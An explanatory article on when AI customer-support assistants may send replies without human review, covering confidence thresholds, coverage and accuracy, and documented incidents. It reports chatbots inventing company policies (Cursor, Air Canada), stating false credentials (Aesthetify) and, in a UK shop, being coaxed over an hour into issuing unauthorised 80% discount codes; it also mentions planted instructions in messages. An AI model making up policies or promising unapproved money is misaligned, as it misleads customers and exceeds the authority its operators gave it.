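# When AI support assistants may reply to customers without human review

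## How an AI support reply is written, checked and sent

An AI support assistant is software that writes replies to a company's customers by email or chat. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write new text. Companies use these assistants for routine requests about late parcels, returns, forgotten passwords and charges the customer doesn't recognise.

The assistant can work in two modes. In draft mode, it writes a reply, and a staff member reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it. On autopilot, it sends the reply without anyone reading it first, either for all messages or only for those the company has chosen. Aissist's vendor guide *Auto-Pilot and Co-Pilot* names both modes in its title, while *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) calls them "copilot mode" and "automation mode".

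The same software can answer customers directly and help staff answer them. Elastic, a software company, lets customers put questions to its Support Assistant. When a customer opens a support case, Elastic's engineers use the same assistant, but they are instructed to treat its output as a hypothesis and check it against the official documentation. A company can therefore switch between the two uses by changing settings and staff practice, without changing the model.

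### From the customer's email to the reply

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that she bought a desk lamp three weeks ago and finds it too bright. She asks whether she can return it and who pays the postage.

A filter checks her email first. At Gorgias, which sells an assistant to online shops, the filter looks for phishing, spam and other threats, then checks whether the message falls under a topic the shop has excluded. A shop's exclusion list names the topics or actions that always go to a person. Her question about a lamp passes both checks.

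The system then searches for information, because the language model on its own contains neither the shop's current returns policy nor this customer's order. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer-service system in live use runs this search. A language model sorts the message into one of seven kinds of request and rewrites it as a search query. Two processes then run in parallel. One searches the help articles by shared words and by similarity of meaning, merges the results and re-ranks them. The other reads the account details the system has permission to see and works out which company rules apply to them. For the lamp, the article search might find a returns page with a 30-day limit, and the account search might show that the customer bought the lamp in a clearance sale, where the limit is 14 days.

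The system then chooses whether to answer, ask the customer for a missing detail, or hand the conversation to a person. In Wu and colleagues' design, a language model makes that choice, but ordinary program code limits the number of clarifying questions and enforces the handover rules. Some assistants also carry out tasks before they reply. Gorgias's assistant can change a delivery address or cancel a subscription, so its mistakes can affect a customer's order or account as well as the wording of the reply.

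The draft then gets a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the reply is to be correct. The score can come from the search, the model that wrote the text or a separate checker. Gorgias uses a second AI model as the checker, and the assistant sends the reply only if its score reaches the threshold, the minimum for sending a reply without review.

Products differ in how they handle a reply that isn't good enough to send. Gorgias's assistant tells the customer and hands the conversation to staff. SwiftCase's *The email the AI answers on its own* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 1 with two cut-offs. At 0.85 or above, the software sends the reply and records it on the case's timeline. Between 0.70 and 0.85, the draft goes to a handler with a list of risks, such as a missing required detail. Escalation means passing a message or draft to a person instead of replying automatically.

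A support system applies a threshold outside the model, after the model has finished its reply. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model for fast decisions, distinguishes this from abstention, where the model has been trained to give "I don't know" as a possible answer. A support system can use both. The assistant might find nothing on lamps and decline to answer, or it might write a fluent reply that the system then holds back because of its low score.

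### Who switches automatic sending on

Under a default human send, a person sends every reply until the business changes the setting. Nylas, which publishes recipes for developers who build email software, describes a support agent that drafts a reply only when a message passes two checks. The first is a confidence threshold for how well the message matches the company's help articles, and the second is a risk tier that keeps legally or commercially sensitive messages away from the agent. A person still reviews every draft, however high its confidence score.

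Autopilot is opt-in when it stays off until someone with authority in the business switches it on. Fin, an assistant from the software company Intercom, works this way for email. According to Sher's *Deploy Fin AI Agent over email*, Fin doesn't answer any emails until an administrator explicitly sets it up to do so, even if the business has already forwarded its support inbox to the system and set a reply address.

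### Coverage, accuracy and the two errors

Autopilot's coverage is the share of all replies that go out without review. Its accuracy of sent replies is the share of those automatic replies that are correct. Suppose the assistant writes 100 drafts in a day, 60 reach the threshold and go out automatically, and 57 of those are correct. Coverage is then 60%, and accuracy of sent replies is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

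In symbols, take *N* drafts and a threshold τ. Let *S*(τ) be the number of drafts that score τ or more, and *C*(τ) the number of those that are correct. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{S(\tau)}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy of sent replies}(\tau) = \frac{C(\tau)}{S(\tau)}.$$

Technical papers use other names for the same quantities. *GLiDE* uses "selective risk" for the error rate among accepted answers (5% here), which is one minus the accuracy. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a medical paper with the same structure, uses "selective accuracy" for the accuracy.

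The example assumes that the assistant drafted a reply to every message. If another 20 messages had gone straight to staff because of the exclusion list, the company would have answered 120 messages and coverage would be 50%. A vendor could still quote 60% by leaving those 20 out of the count.

Neither number says anything about the 40 drafts that stayed behind. Suppose 30 of them were correct too. The threshold has then made two kinds of error: it let 3 wrong replies out, and it held 30 right ones back. A wrong reply that goes out reaches a customer who may act on it. A right reply that stays in the queue costs staff time and makes the customer wait. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, as these invented figures for the same 100 drafts show (87 are correct in all):

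| Threshold | Sent | Correct among sent | Coverage | Accuracy of sent replies | Wrong replies sent | Right replies held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 40 | 39 | 40% | 97.5% | 1 | 48 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 57 | 60% | 95% | 3 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 73 | 80% | 91% | 7 | 14 |
| 0 (send everything) | 100 | 87 | 100% | 87% | 13 | 0 |

The trade-off between risking an error and declining to answer is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline, given the penalties for errors and for declining.

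Raising the threshold can't increase the number of wrong replies sent, because it only holds more replies back. It improves the accuracy of the replies sent only if the score tends to rank correct drafts above incorrect ones, a property called discrimination. If the scores in the example were random numbers, the 60 highest-scoring drafts would include about 52 correct ones, and accuracy would stay near 87% wherever the company set the threshold.

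Figures from real deployments are broadly similar, though their definitions rarely match. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an automation rate of 80.8% for a support agent in live use, compared with 63.3% for a scripted bot. Trained assessors read random samples of the conversations, and the agent had to keep its critical-error rate at or below 5%. This resembles the 95% above but is easier to meet, because lesser mistakes don't count against the agent.

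### From stored answers to composed ones

Companies were sending automated support replies without human review decades ago. Rice, Hsu and colleagues (1996) describe EZ Reader, which Chase Manhattan Bank put into service in early 1996. The program used rules to check each email for telling words and patterns. If the rules weren't enough to decide how to handle the email, it compared the message with about 300 past cases, partly by counting the three-letter sequences they had in common. It then either sent one or more prepared replies from a stored set, or referred the email to staff with a priority and suggested replies. Reports of fraud and lost cards went to staff at the highest priority.

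The team at Chase tracked the "automatic throughput percentage", their term for coverage. In early testing it varied between 20% and 80%, dropping whenever many messages with unexpected content came in. The team estimated that staff got 98% of emails right and set the program's accuracy goal at 95% of that, or about 93%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the goal as 95%.

Siebel Smart Answer let each company that used it set how confident the software had to be before it answered an email automatically. The company sorted past emails into categories such as order status or product complaint, and the software learned to recognise them. For each new email, it returned category names with scores. According to Oracle's *Setting Up Auto Response*, a guide page from June 2003, an administrator gave a category a threshold, a whole number from 0 to 99, and attached a stored template or solution. With the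 threshold at 90, the software sent the stored text in reply to any email it placed in that category with at least 90% confidence. Oracle's *Configuring and Implementing Siebel Smart Answer* notes that the system could instead suggest categories of response to staff, so the same scores could also support a form of human review.

In these systems the score measured how well the software had recognised the question. That was a decent indicator of whether the answer was right, because someone at the company had written the answer beforehand. If the software put the email in the right category, it sent an approved text. The text might be out of date or not quite to the point, but the software couldn't invent a returns policy. This is why one older product could claim to estimate whether the answer itself was right. destinationCRM's *KANA Automates Customer Response* says Banter Server, an engine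 for answering email, gives the statistical likelihood that an answer is correct.

A language model can recognise a customer's question correctly and still write a wrong answer. In the lamp example, the Siebel approach would recognise a question about returns and send the returns policy, and the customer would have to find the line about clearance goods herself. An AI support assistant writes a new reply for her. It might tell her that she has 30 days to return the lamp and so has over a week left, which is wrong because the lamp came from the sale. The assistant made the error when it applied the policy to her order, and a recognition score doesn't measure that step.

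Recognition scores are still in use. UiPath's *Selecting label confidence thresholds* describes one that measures how confident the software is that a label applies to a customer's email. This score is a sound basis for routing the email to the right team but a poor one for sending a composed reply.

A score from the search step has a similar weakness, because search quality is only loosely related to answer quality. When Wu and colleagues tested their system on 309 past queries, the right help article was in the top 50 results 97% of the time but came first only 56% of the time. The final answer can still be right when the ranking is wrong, since the language model receives several candidates and may use a better one. On a separate set of 200 conversations, a better ranking program raised the share of queries with the right article on top from 69% to 79%, while the accuracy of whole conversations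 rose only two points, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

Their design also shows that a system that writes new replies can still draw on stored answers. The model selects an entry from the company's list of known issues, and a later stage writes the reply from that entry and the supporting evidence. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of sampled conversations accurate, against 79% for the company's previous system. About one in ten were still not judged accurate, even though the builders had carefully restricted what the system could do.

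### Why email and live chat differ

Everything so far applies to both email and chat, but an email reply can wait longer. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes immediate interaction with a chatbot or a live agent from delayed resolution by email. A draft email about the lamp can wait twenty minutes for someone to read it, and the customer will probably not notice. In chat, a twenty-minute wait is a failure of service, whatever the reply contains.

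The slower pace of email also helps the software. Intercom's *Fin over email* explains that when the company extended Fin from chat to email, its engineers could run more complex queries to the language model for each answer without a noticeable effect on response times.

Email is harder to get right than chat. According to a training course from Fin, chat customers tend to send one short question at a time, while an email often contains several and calls for one thorough reply. The lamp email had two. If an email asks three questions, and the assistant has a 95% chance of getting each one right independently of the others, the whole reply will be right only about 86% of the time. The customer can also forward an email or keep it as a record. In the course, Fin advises companies to expect results around 10% lower on email than on chat, and attributes part of the difference to deliberate caution,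 since its email setup passes more cases to staff.

Draft mode in chat requires someone on staff to read drafts as they appear. If nobody is there, the customer gets no reply, so a company that can't staff its chat at night has to choose between autopilot and a message asking the customer to come back later. Customers who wait too long often leave. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies people who leave a text conversation without telling the system. According to *Closing the Service* (2026), they often make up more than 20% of customers. In the records, they can look the same as customers who received a correct answer and closed the window, which makes it hard to tell who got help.

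## Harms from replies that nobody checked

In an unchecked reply, an assistant can state a policy the company doesn't have, promise a customer money or an exception, or give one customer's data to another. It can treat a formal complaint as an ordinary question, or answer a grieving customer with a list of fees. It may also follow instructions that someone has planted in a message, and then disclose or do something the company never intended. False statements tend to be the best documented of these harms, because the customer has the wrong answer in writing.

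### False statements about the company

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date on the ticket, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision on Moffatt's small claim in British Columbia. Air Canada's policy did not allow any reduction once the journey was complete. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the page with that policy.

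Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for C$845.38. On the day of the first purchase, an airline agent told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the agent said whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, then spent weeks emailing the airline, and on 5 February 2023 sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but still gave no refund.

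Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. It added that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the website. It also relied on the terms of its tariff, the standard conditions of its tickets, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires the claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline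 was responsible for everything on it. The airline also had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or have to check one against the other.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 on the decision's own figures, because the decision understates what Moffatt paid by $10 and overstates the reduced outbound fare by $10.

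The ruling is a Canadian small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind courts in the United States, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles. According to the same analysis, it is significant that Rivers needed hardly any AI-specific law to reach his result.

A staff member could have caught the mistake in the chatbot's answer, but only by checking it against the correct policy, which was one click away. The answer was polite, specific and plausible, so a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it. A reviewer who knew bereavement fares or opened the link would have seen the contradiction.

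A confidence threshold would probably have let the answer through if the score measured how well the software had recognised the question, because the question was plain and named the fare. A separate checker that compared the draft with the linked page would have been much more likely to catch the error. The decision doesn't mention a score, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists the case under hallucinations, the false outputs that AI systems make up, but that may be wrong. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have sent text that an employee had written in advance. If so, the airline needed someone to check its stored answers, and a check on each outgoing message would have been a second chance to find the same error.

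In April 2025, the AI support assistant for Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, invented a company policy. Some users were being logged out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who asked about it got an email from the AI assistant, under the name "Sam", saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. After one user described the exchange on Hacker News and Reddit, forums popular with developers, others reported that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

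Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that users were free to run Cursor on several machines and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*. He said the company was investigating whether a recent change to make login sessions more secure had caused the logouts. According to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Cursor refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI responses in its email support. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and Cursor has since fixed it.

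It is unclear how much business Cursor lost. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" at the top of her article and of reports of cancellations further down. She doesn't say how many customers cancelled or how many received Sam's email. eWeek reports that some users threatened to cancel. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, qualifies its account with "reportedly" and "allegedly".

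An employee who knew the product would probably have caught Sam's mistake, because Cursor allowed customers to use several machines and had no policy against it. A newer employee might have believed the reply, because Cursor had just changed how sessions worked and a new login rule would have explained the symptoms well. For the same reason, the reply could have received a high score based on the language model's own certainty, but checking it against Cursor's documents should have produced a low score. Truell doesn't mention any score in the posts quoted by NDTV and Slashdot.

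The reply also did some damage that correcting the policy wouldn't repair. These customers were reporting a bug, and Sam's email explained it away. A customer who believed the email had no reason to write again, so Cursor lost a report it needed. No help article could have contained the right answer because the company didn't know the cause yet, so the assistant should have passed the message to a person.

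In a German case from the same month, a company's chatbot gave false answers even though the company's own documents were correct. The company, Aesthetify, offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, neither of whom is a specialist in plastic surgery. When asked on 3 April 2025 whether they were, the chatbot on the company's website said yes. In reply to two differently worded questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

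A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company took the chatbot offline, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. It admitted the answers were false but didn't sign the binding undertaking the association had asked for, so the association sued.

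In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify. As DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains, the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, which puts the ruling in line with *Moffatt*. Aesthetify had argued that the software worked autonomously and that nobody had decided on the individual answers. The court answered that the company had set the limits within which the chatbot worked, and it took the fact that the chatbot was easy to fix as proof that the company controlled it. Aesthetify had also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The court thought that many consumers instead trust a machine because they expect it to make fewer mistakes than a person.

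The court ordered the company to pay €260 for the warning letter and to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Both sides agreed that the company's website texts and stored answers contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked there. The language model may have attached a colleague's title to the directors, though the court didn't establish this. That would be the same sort of error as with the clearance lamp, where true pieces of information were combined into a false statement.

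Almost anyone on the practice's staff would have caught the error, since they would know whether their directors were plastic surgeons. A score threshold might not have caught it, because the website had plenty of text about doctors and specialist titles, so the score from the search step could well have been high. A checker that looked for a sentence giving those titles to these two doctors would have found none. There is no record of whether the chatbot scored its answers at all.

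Unchecked replies can also give customers wrong prices. In February 2026 customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, noticed its assistant, Olive, talking about its "mother". Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* reports that those remarks seem to have been scripts that someone wrote years earlier, which the system sent when a customer typed something resembling a date of birth. Tests also turned up wrong prices for basic items. The article suggests that Olive may have had a weak connection to current price data, in which case it could give an old price with no sign that it was old. An employee would have to look up the price to notice the error, and a checker would need access to the same live data.

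### Promises of money

Early in February 2026, the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that its chat assistant had given a customer 80% off. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* relies only on that post for the incident, so the facts are one party's account, and nobody seems to have verified them. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服傳「自作主張」生成兩折優惠 英國小店取消訂單 恐陷入法律糾紛* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the same post, the assistant had worked well for over six months, answering basic questions and taking order details between 6pm and 9am, when the office was closed.

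The customer chatted with the assistant for an hour, first testing its arithmetic and praising the results, then moving on to the discount on an imaginary order. The assistant made up a discount code, first for 25% off and later for 80%. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. In Hinojosa's version, the shop's system rejected the code, and the customer got round this by paying a deposit and writing the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the money. Sing Tao Headline adds that the customer refused to accept this, gave the business three days to honour the discount and threatened to go to the small-claims court.

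Any employee would have stopped the first code, because the shop's rules required a person to approve every discount, but the shop was running the assistant at that hour because no employee was there. The shop could have held messages about discounts until morning. A confidence threshold would have been less dependable, because the customer raised the discount in small steps, and a checker that looked at one reply at a time might have passed each one as reasonable given the conversation so far. The post doesn't seem to have mentioned a confidence score. By Hinojosa's account, the ordering system limited the loss because it didn't recognise the code.

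Hinojosa argues that businesses should have to keep their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. This doctrine binds a company to a deal when the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe that its agent could make the deal. It would cover a customer who asks about a discount, gets a code and uses it in good faith. The British customer is a poor test of the idea, because someone who has to coax a chatbot for an hour to get 80% off, and then sees the shop's system refuse the code, has good reason to suspect that the offer isn't genuine.

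A court in China has refused to enforce a chatbot's promise, though the chatbot wasn't a support assistant. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI system to look up a university, and the system invented a campus and kept stating that it existed. It then offered him compensation if the information was wrong (100,000 yuan, or about $14,400, according to City News Service) and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 because an AI system has no legal capacity and so can't make a binding offer. Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the judgment as final.

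This is consistent with *Moffatt*. Liang asked a general chatbot about somebody else's university, whereas Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. Moffatt won because a careless statement led to a loss, and didn't have to show that the chatbot's answer was a contract. A company can therefore be liable for misleading a customer even if its chatbot's answer wasn't a binding promise.

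### Accurate replies that still do harm

Suppose a bank's customer writes, "That transfer was not mine." The assistant correctly explains how transfers work and how long they take, but nobody at the bank learns that the customer has reported a possible fraud. The analysis on Mondaq calls this a problem with the input, because the failure lies in how the customer's message is handled. Disputed payments, withdrawn permissions and requests for an adjustment because of a disability can all be missed in the same way, and under some laws such a message starts a formal procedure. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, listed failures to recognise disputes among the recurring risks of chatbots in finance, along with inaccurate answers and poor access to human help.

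A threshold on the reply's correctness does not protect against this problem, because the reply is correct and deserves a high score. A person would probably notice the problem if they read the customer's message first, but a reviewer who only skims the draft for mistakes could approve it.

Messages from people in distress raise a similar difficulty. A widow asks a phone company to close her late husband's account, and the assistant correctly explains the cancellation fee and asks the account holder to confirm the request. An employee reviewing that reply would almost certainly rewrite it. In a graver case, a customer who is behind on payments writes that he can't see a way to go on living. He needs a person quickly, and draft mode doesn't guarantee one, because the draft may wait in a queue until Monday morning. The company has to detect the message when it arrives and alert someone at once.

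Mistakes with personal data usually happen before the assistant writes anything. Say two customers of the lamp shop have the same name, and the system finds the wrong one's order. The reply then gives a stranger's address and purchases. A checker that compares the reply with the retrieved record finds no fault, because the two match. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to compare the record with the sender's email address, which is easy to forget when the draft looks fine. This error is also harder to put right than a false policy, because the shop can honour a returns period it stated by mistake but can't undo the disclosure of an address.

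Sometimes the company shouldn't have answered at all. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that the assistant at Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord. That work is illegal in Queensland without a licence. Bunnings tightened the assistant's safeguards afterwards. The article criticises the reply on legal grounds and reports no error in the steps, so a checker that looked only for technical mistakes might have passed them. A reviewer in Queensland might have known the law, but one who answered customers from all over Australia might not have.

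### The same mistake in many replies

If an assistant sends 5,000 automatic replies a week and 1% of them are wrong, it sends 50 wrong replies a week. These might be unrelated mistakes, or they might all have one cause and leave 50 customers with the same problem.

Under the second possibility, the 50 might be all the customers who ask about returning clearance goods, and the assistant might wrongly give every one of them the ordinary 30-day limit. Its accuracy over the whole week would still be 99%, but its accuracy on clearance returns would be zero.

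One employee who misunderstands the same rule gives fewer customers the wrong answer. If each employee answers 300 emails a week, the company needs about 17 people to answer 5,000. If the clearance questions are spread evenly among them, the confused employee gets about three a week, and the other 47 customers receive the right answer. There's also a fair chance that somebody notices the mistake, because a customer who writes back may reach a colleague who knows the rule.

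The number of customers affected is the weekly number of wrong replies multiplied by the number of weeks before somebody acts. At Air Canada, 89 days passed between the chatbot's answer to Moffatt and the email in which a representative wrote that the airline had noted the problem. At 50 wrong replies a week, the shop's assistant would mislead about 636 customers in that time, and the confused employee about 38. (How many other people Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about bereavement fares isn't in the decision.)

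The difference is smaller when employees share the source of their mistake. If a manager puts the wrong returns period into a template, all 17 will send it. An assistant built on a language model also doesn't always repeat itself exactly. Aesthetify's chatbot gave the directors three different titles in answer to three questions. But central control has the advantage that one correction can fix every later reply. Aesthetify corrected its chatbot with an instruction and a word filter, whereas a manager with 17 employees has to make sure that each of them has understood the new rule. A fast fix helps little until someone finds the error, though, and on autopilot the person who finds it is often a customer.

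### How common these errors are

These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because that would require the total number of replies each assistant sent and the number that were wrong, and the public learned of only one conversation or a handful. Chance also played a large part in which conversations became public. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim of $880 for more than a year without a lawyer. Cursor's customers were software developers, who could complain on a forum full of other developers. Someone who loses £12 because of a wrong returns period will probably neither pursue a claim nor complain publicly. But a strange or funny failure can get much more attention than its importance deserves, as with Olive's mother.

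The 1% in the example is an assumption and may be too low. At the 89.5% accuracy that reviewers found in Wu and colleagues' system, about 525 of the 5,000 replies would fall short each week. That accuracy was measured on whole conversations with one company's customers, and a threshold that held back doubtful replies could considerably reduce the number that fall short.

Human agents give wrong answers too. If they get 98% of emails right, as the team at Chase estimated for the bank's staff, 5,000 replies a week will include 100 wrong ones, twice as many as the assistant sends in the example. One bank's estimate from thirty years ago is weak evidence, but a fair comparison has to count human errors. People make mistakes even in careful work published under their own names. The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt*, for example, has a $20 error in the damages.

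## Human sending as the default: the arguments, the objections and the evidence

People also get customers' questions wrong, so a company needs a reason to have a person send every reply. The best reason is that when a company first connects an AI support assistant to its inbox, nobody knows how often the assistant will be wrong about that company's products, rules and customers. Vendors publish only averages. For example, Indriawan's *How to set up AI auto-reply in Help Scout* reports that Help Scout, which sells support software, says its automatic assistant resolves 73.19% of interactions. A shop whose returns page is two years out of date can expect worse, and a resolved conversation may still have contained a wrong answer.

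Finding out takes a while. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how many drafts a worker has to check before it makes sense to stop checking. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips out takes 600. Checking then pays as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* drafts in a row are all correct is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *q*, the worker needs enough correct drafts to push that chance down to 5%:

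$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

For 0.85%, that means checking 352 drafts and finding every one correct. A shop that gets 5,000 emails a week receives that many in about half a day, but it needs 352 correct drafts for each kind of question. If 50 customers a week ask about returning clearance goods, checking enough drafts on that question takes seven weeks, and all of them must be correct.

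Sending a wrong reply is also harder to undo than holding a correct one for human review, since the held reply can still go out ten minutes later. The company cannot recall a wrong reply, and the customer may act on it before a correction arrives, as Moffatt did.

Review also gives the company data it will need later to choose a confidence threshold. Each time an employee sends, edits or discards a draft, the company gets a judgement it can compare with the draft's confidence score. When the assistant replies without review, the company hears mostly from customers who complain.

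An employee who sends a reply under her own name is accountable for it. The company can be liable whether a person or an AI sends the reply, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's answer. But when an employee sends it, the customer can write back to her, she can explain why she made an exception, and she has a personal reason to read the draft before sending it.

### How much a default matters

The starting setting matters because research on defaults suggests that many businesses won't review it. A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, summarised by Columbia Business School, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, and when there were two options, people chose the preselected one about 27% more on average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives a well-known example in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement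 plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

These effects vary a lot. Four experiments and a meta-analysis in *The Limits of Defaults* indicate that the default's advantage becomes trivial or disappears when people have longer to decide. A company may spend weeks choosing its support software, which would suggest a weak effect, but the sending mode is one setting among dozens, and an administrator may spend ten seconds on it. The participants in this research were mostly individuals making choices for themselves, so the claim that many businesses never change the setting is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result.

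If the guess is right, the choice of default should depend on which businesses leave the setting alone. They are probably the ones that have never tested the assistant either. If human sending is the default, such a business pays for some review it may not need. If autopilot is the default, it sends untested replies to all its customers, who bear much of the resulting harm even though they had no say in the setting.

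A vendor could avoid the problem by having no default and making every administrator choose, but on installation day the administrator has no error rate to base a choice on. Requiring a choice can work well when people know what they want, as they did in a donation experiment that *The Limits of Defaults* describes. In that experiment, 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose.

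### Why this doesn't justify a ban

Most of these arguments weaken with time. Once the company has checked enough drafts, it knows how good they are, and after a few thousand judgements the next one adds little. A sent reply still cannot be recalled, but for some replies this hardly matters. A customer who gets the wrong password-reset link, for example, loses a few minutes and writes again.

The case for human sending supports a default that a business can change once it has evidence. A ban on automatic sending would need a much stronger premise, such as that testing can never give a company enough evidence, or that every customer is owed a human reader. Some customers probably are owed one, such as the widow closing her husband's phone account. A company can use an exclusion list to send her message to a person while password links go out automatically.

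A vendor that makes automatic sending needlessly hard to switch on has in effect banned it, so the objections about delay and cost apply in full.

### Delay and cost

In the invented example, 87 of the 100 drafts were correct. Making human sending the default delays those 87 to catch the 13 incorrect ones. If staff leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, a correct draft can wait 63 hours. A customer locked out of her account before a trip would rightly prefer an 87% chance of getting the right answer immediately.

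Having a person send every reply does little harm in email during office hours. In chat, the harm depends on whether anyone is on shift. In the two large studies of support agents described below, a person sent every message and chats got shorter, so people and assistants can share a live chat without slowing it down. But when nobody is on shift, chat customers go unanswered, which is poor service whatever the assistant's error rate. A company that wants to offer chat at night should opt in to automatic replies only for questions it has tested, and tell customers with other questions when a person will be back.

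Review also costs money. An employee who answers 300 emails in a 37.5-hour week spends seven and a half minutes on each. If she could review a draft properly in two minutes, 5,000 emails would take about 167 hours, a week's work for four or five people. That would cost far more than autopilot but far less than the 17 people the shop needs to write every reply by hand.

Evidence from support work suggests that drafts save time. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large business-software company. The company introduced an assistant built on a GPT language model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled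 fifth gained 36%, and the most skilled gained nothing.

The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. They followed 38% of suggestions. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved, which had been 82%, barely changed overall, but both fell slightly among the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents or tempted them to follow a suggestion because it was easier than writing their own reply. Agents who had used the assistant also stayed more productive during outages, when it gave no suggestions, so some of the benefit came from what they had learned by using it.

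This is good evidence that draft mode can pay for itself. It is weaker evidence that human review catches errors, because the company never let the assistant send replies without review, so there is nothing to compare the agents' judgement with. The model is also about six years old, and a better one could save more.

Drafts have worked less well for doctors. Many US health systems now use language models to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and didn't consistently save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers measured a saving of about 20 seconds per response, or 7%, which reviewing and editing may offset. The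 Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations suggests drafts can even add editing work. Two minutes per draft may therefore be optimistic for complicated questions, and it seems generous for a late parcel.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The most serious objection is that reviewers approve whatever draft they are shown. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, like an employee who approves a draft offering 30 days for a clearance lamp. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem the software didn't mention, like an employee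 who approves a correct explanation of bank transfers without noticing that the customer has reported a fraud.

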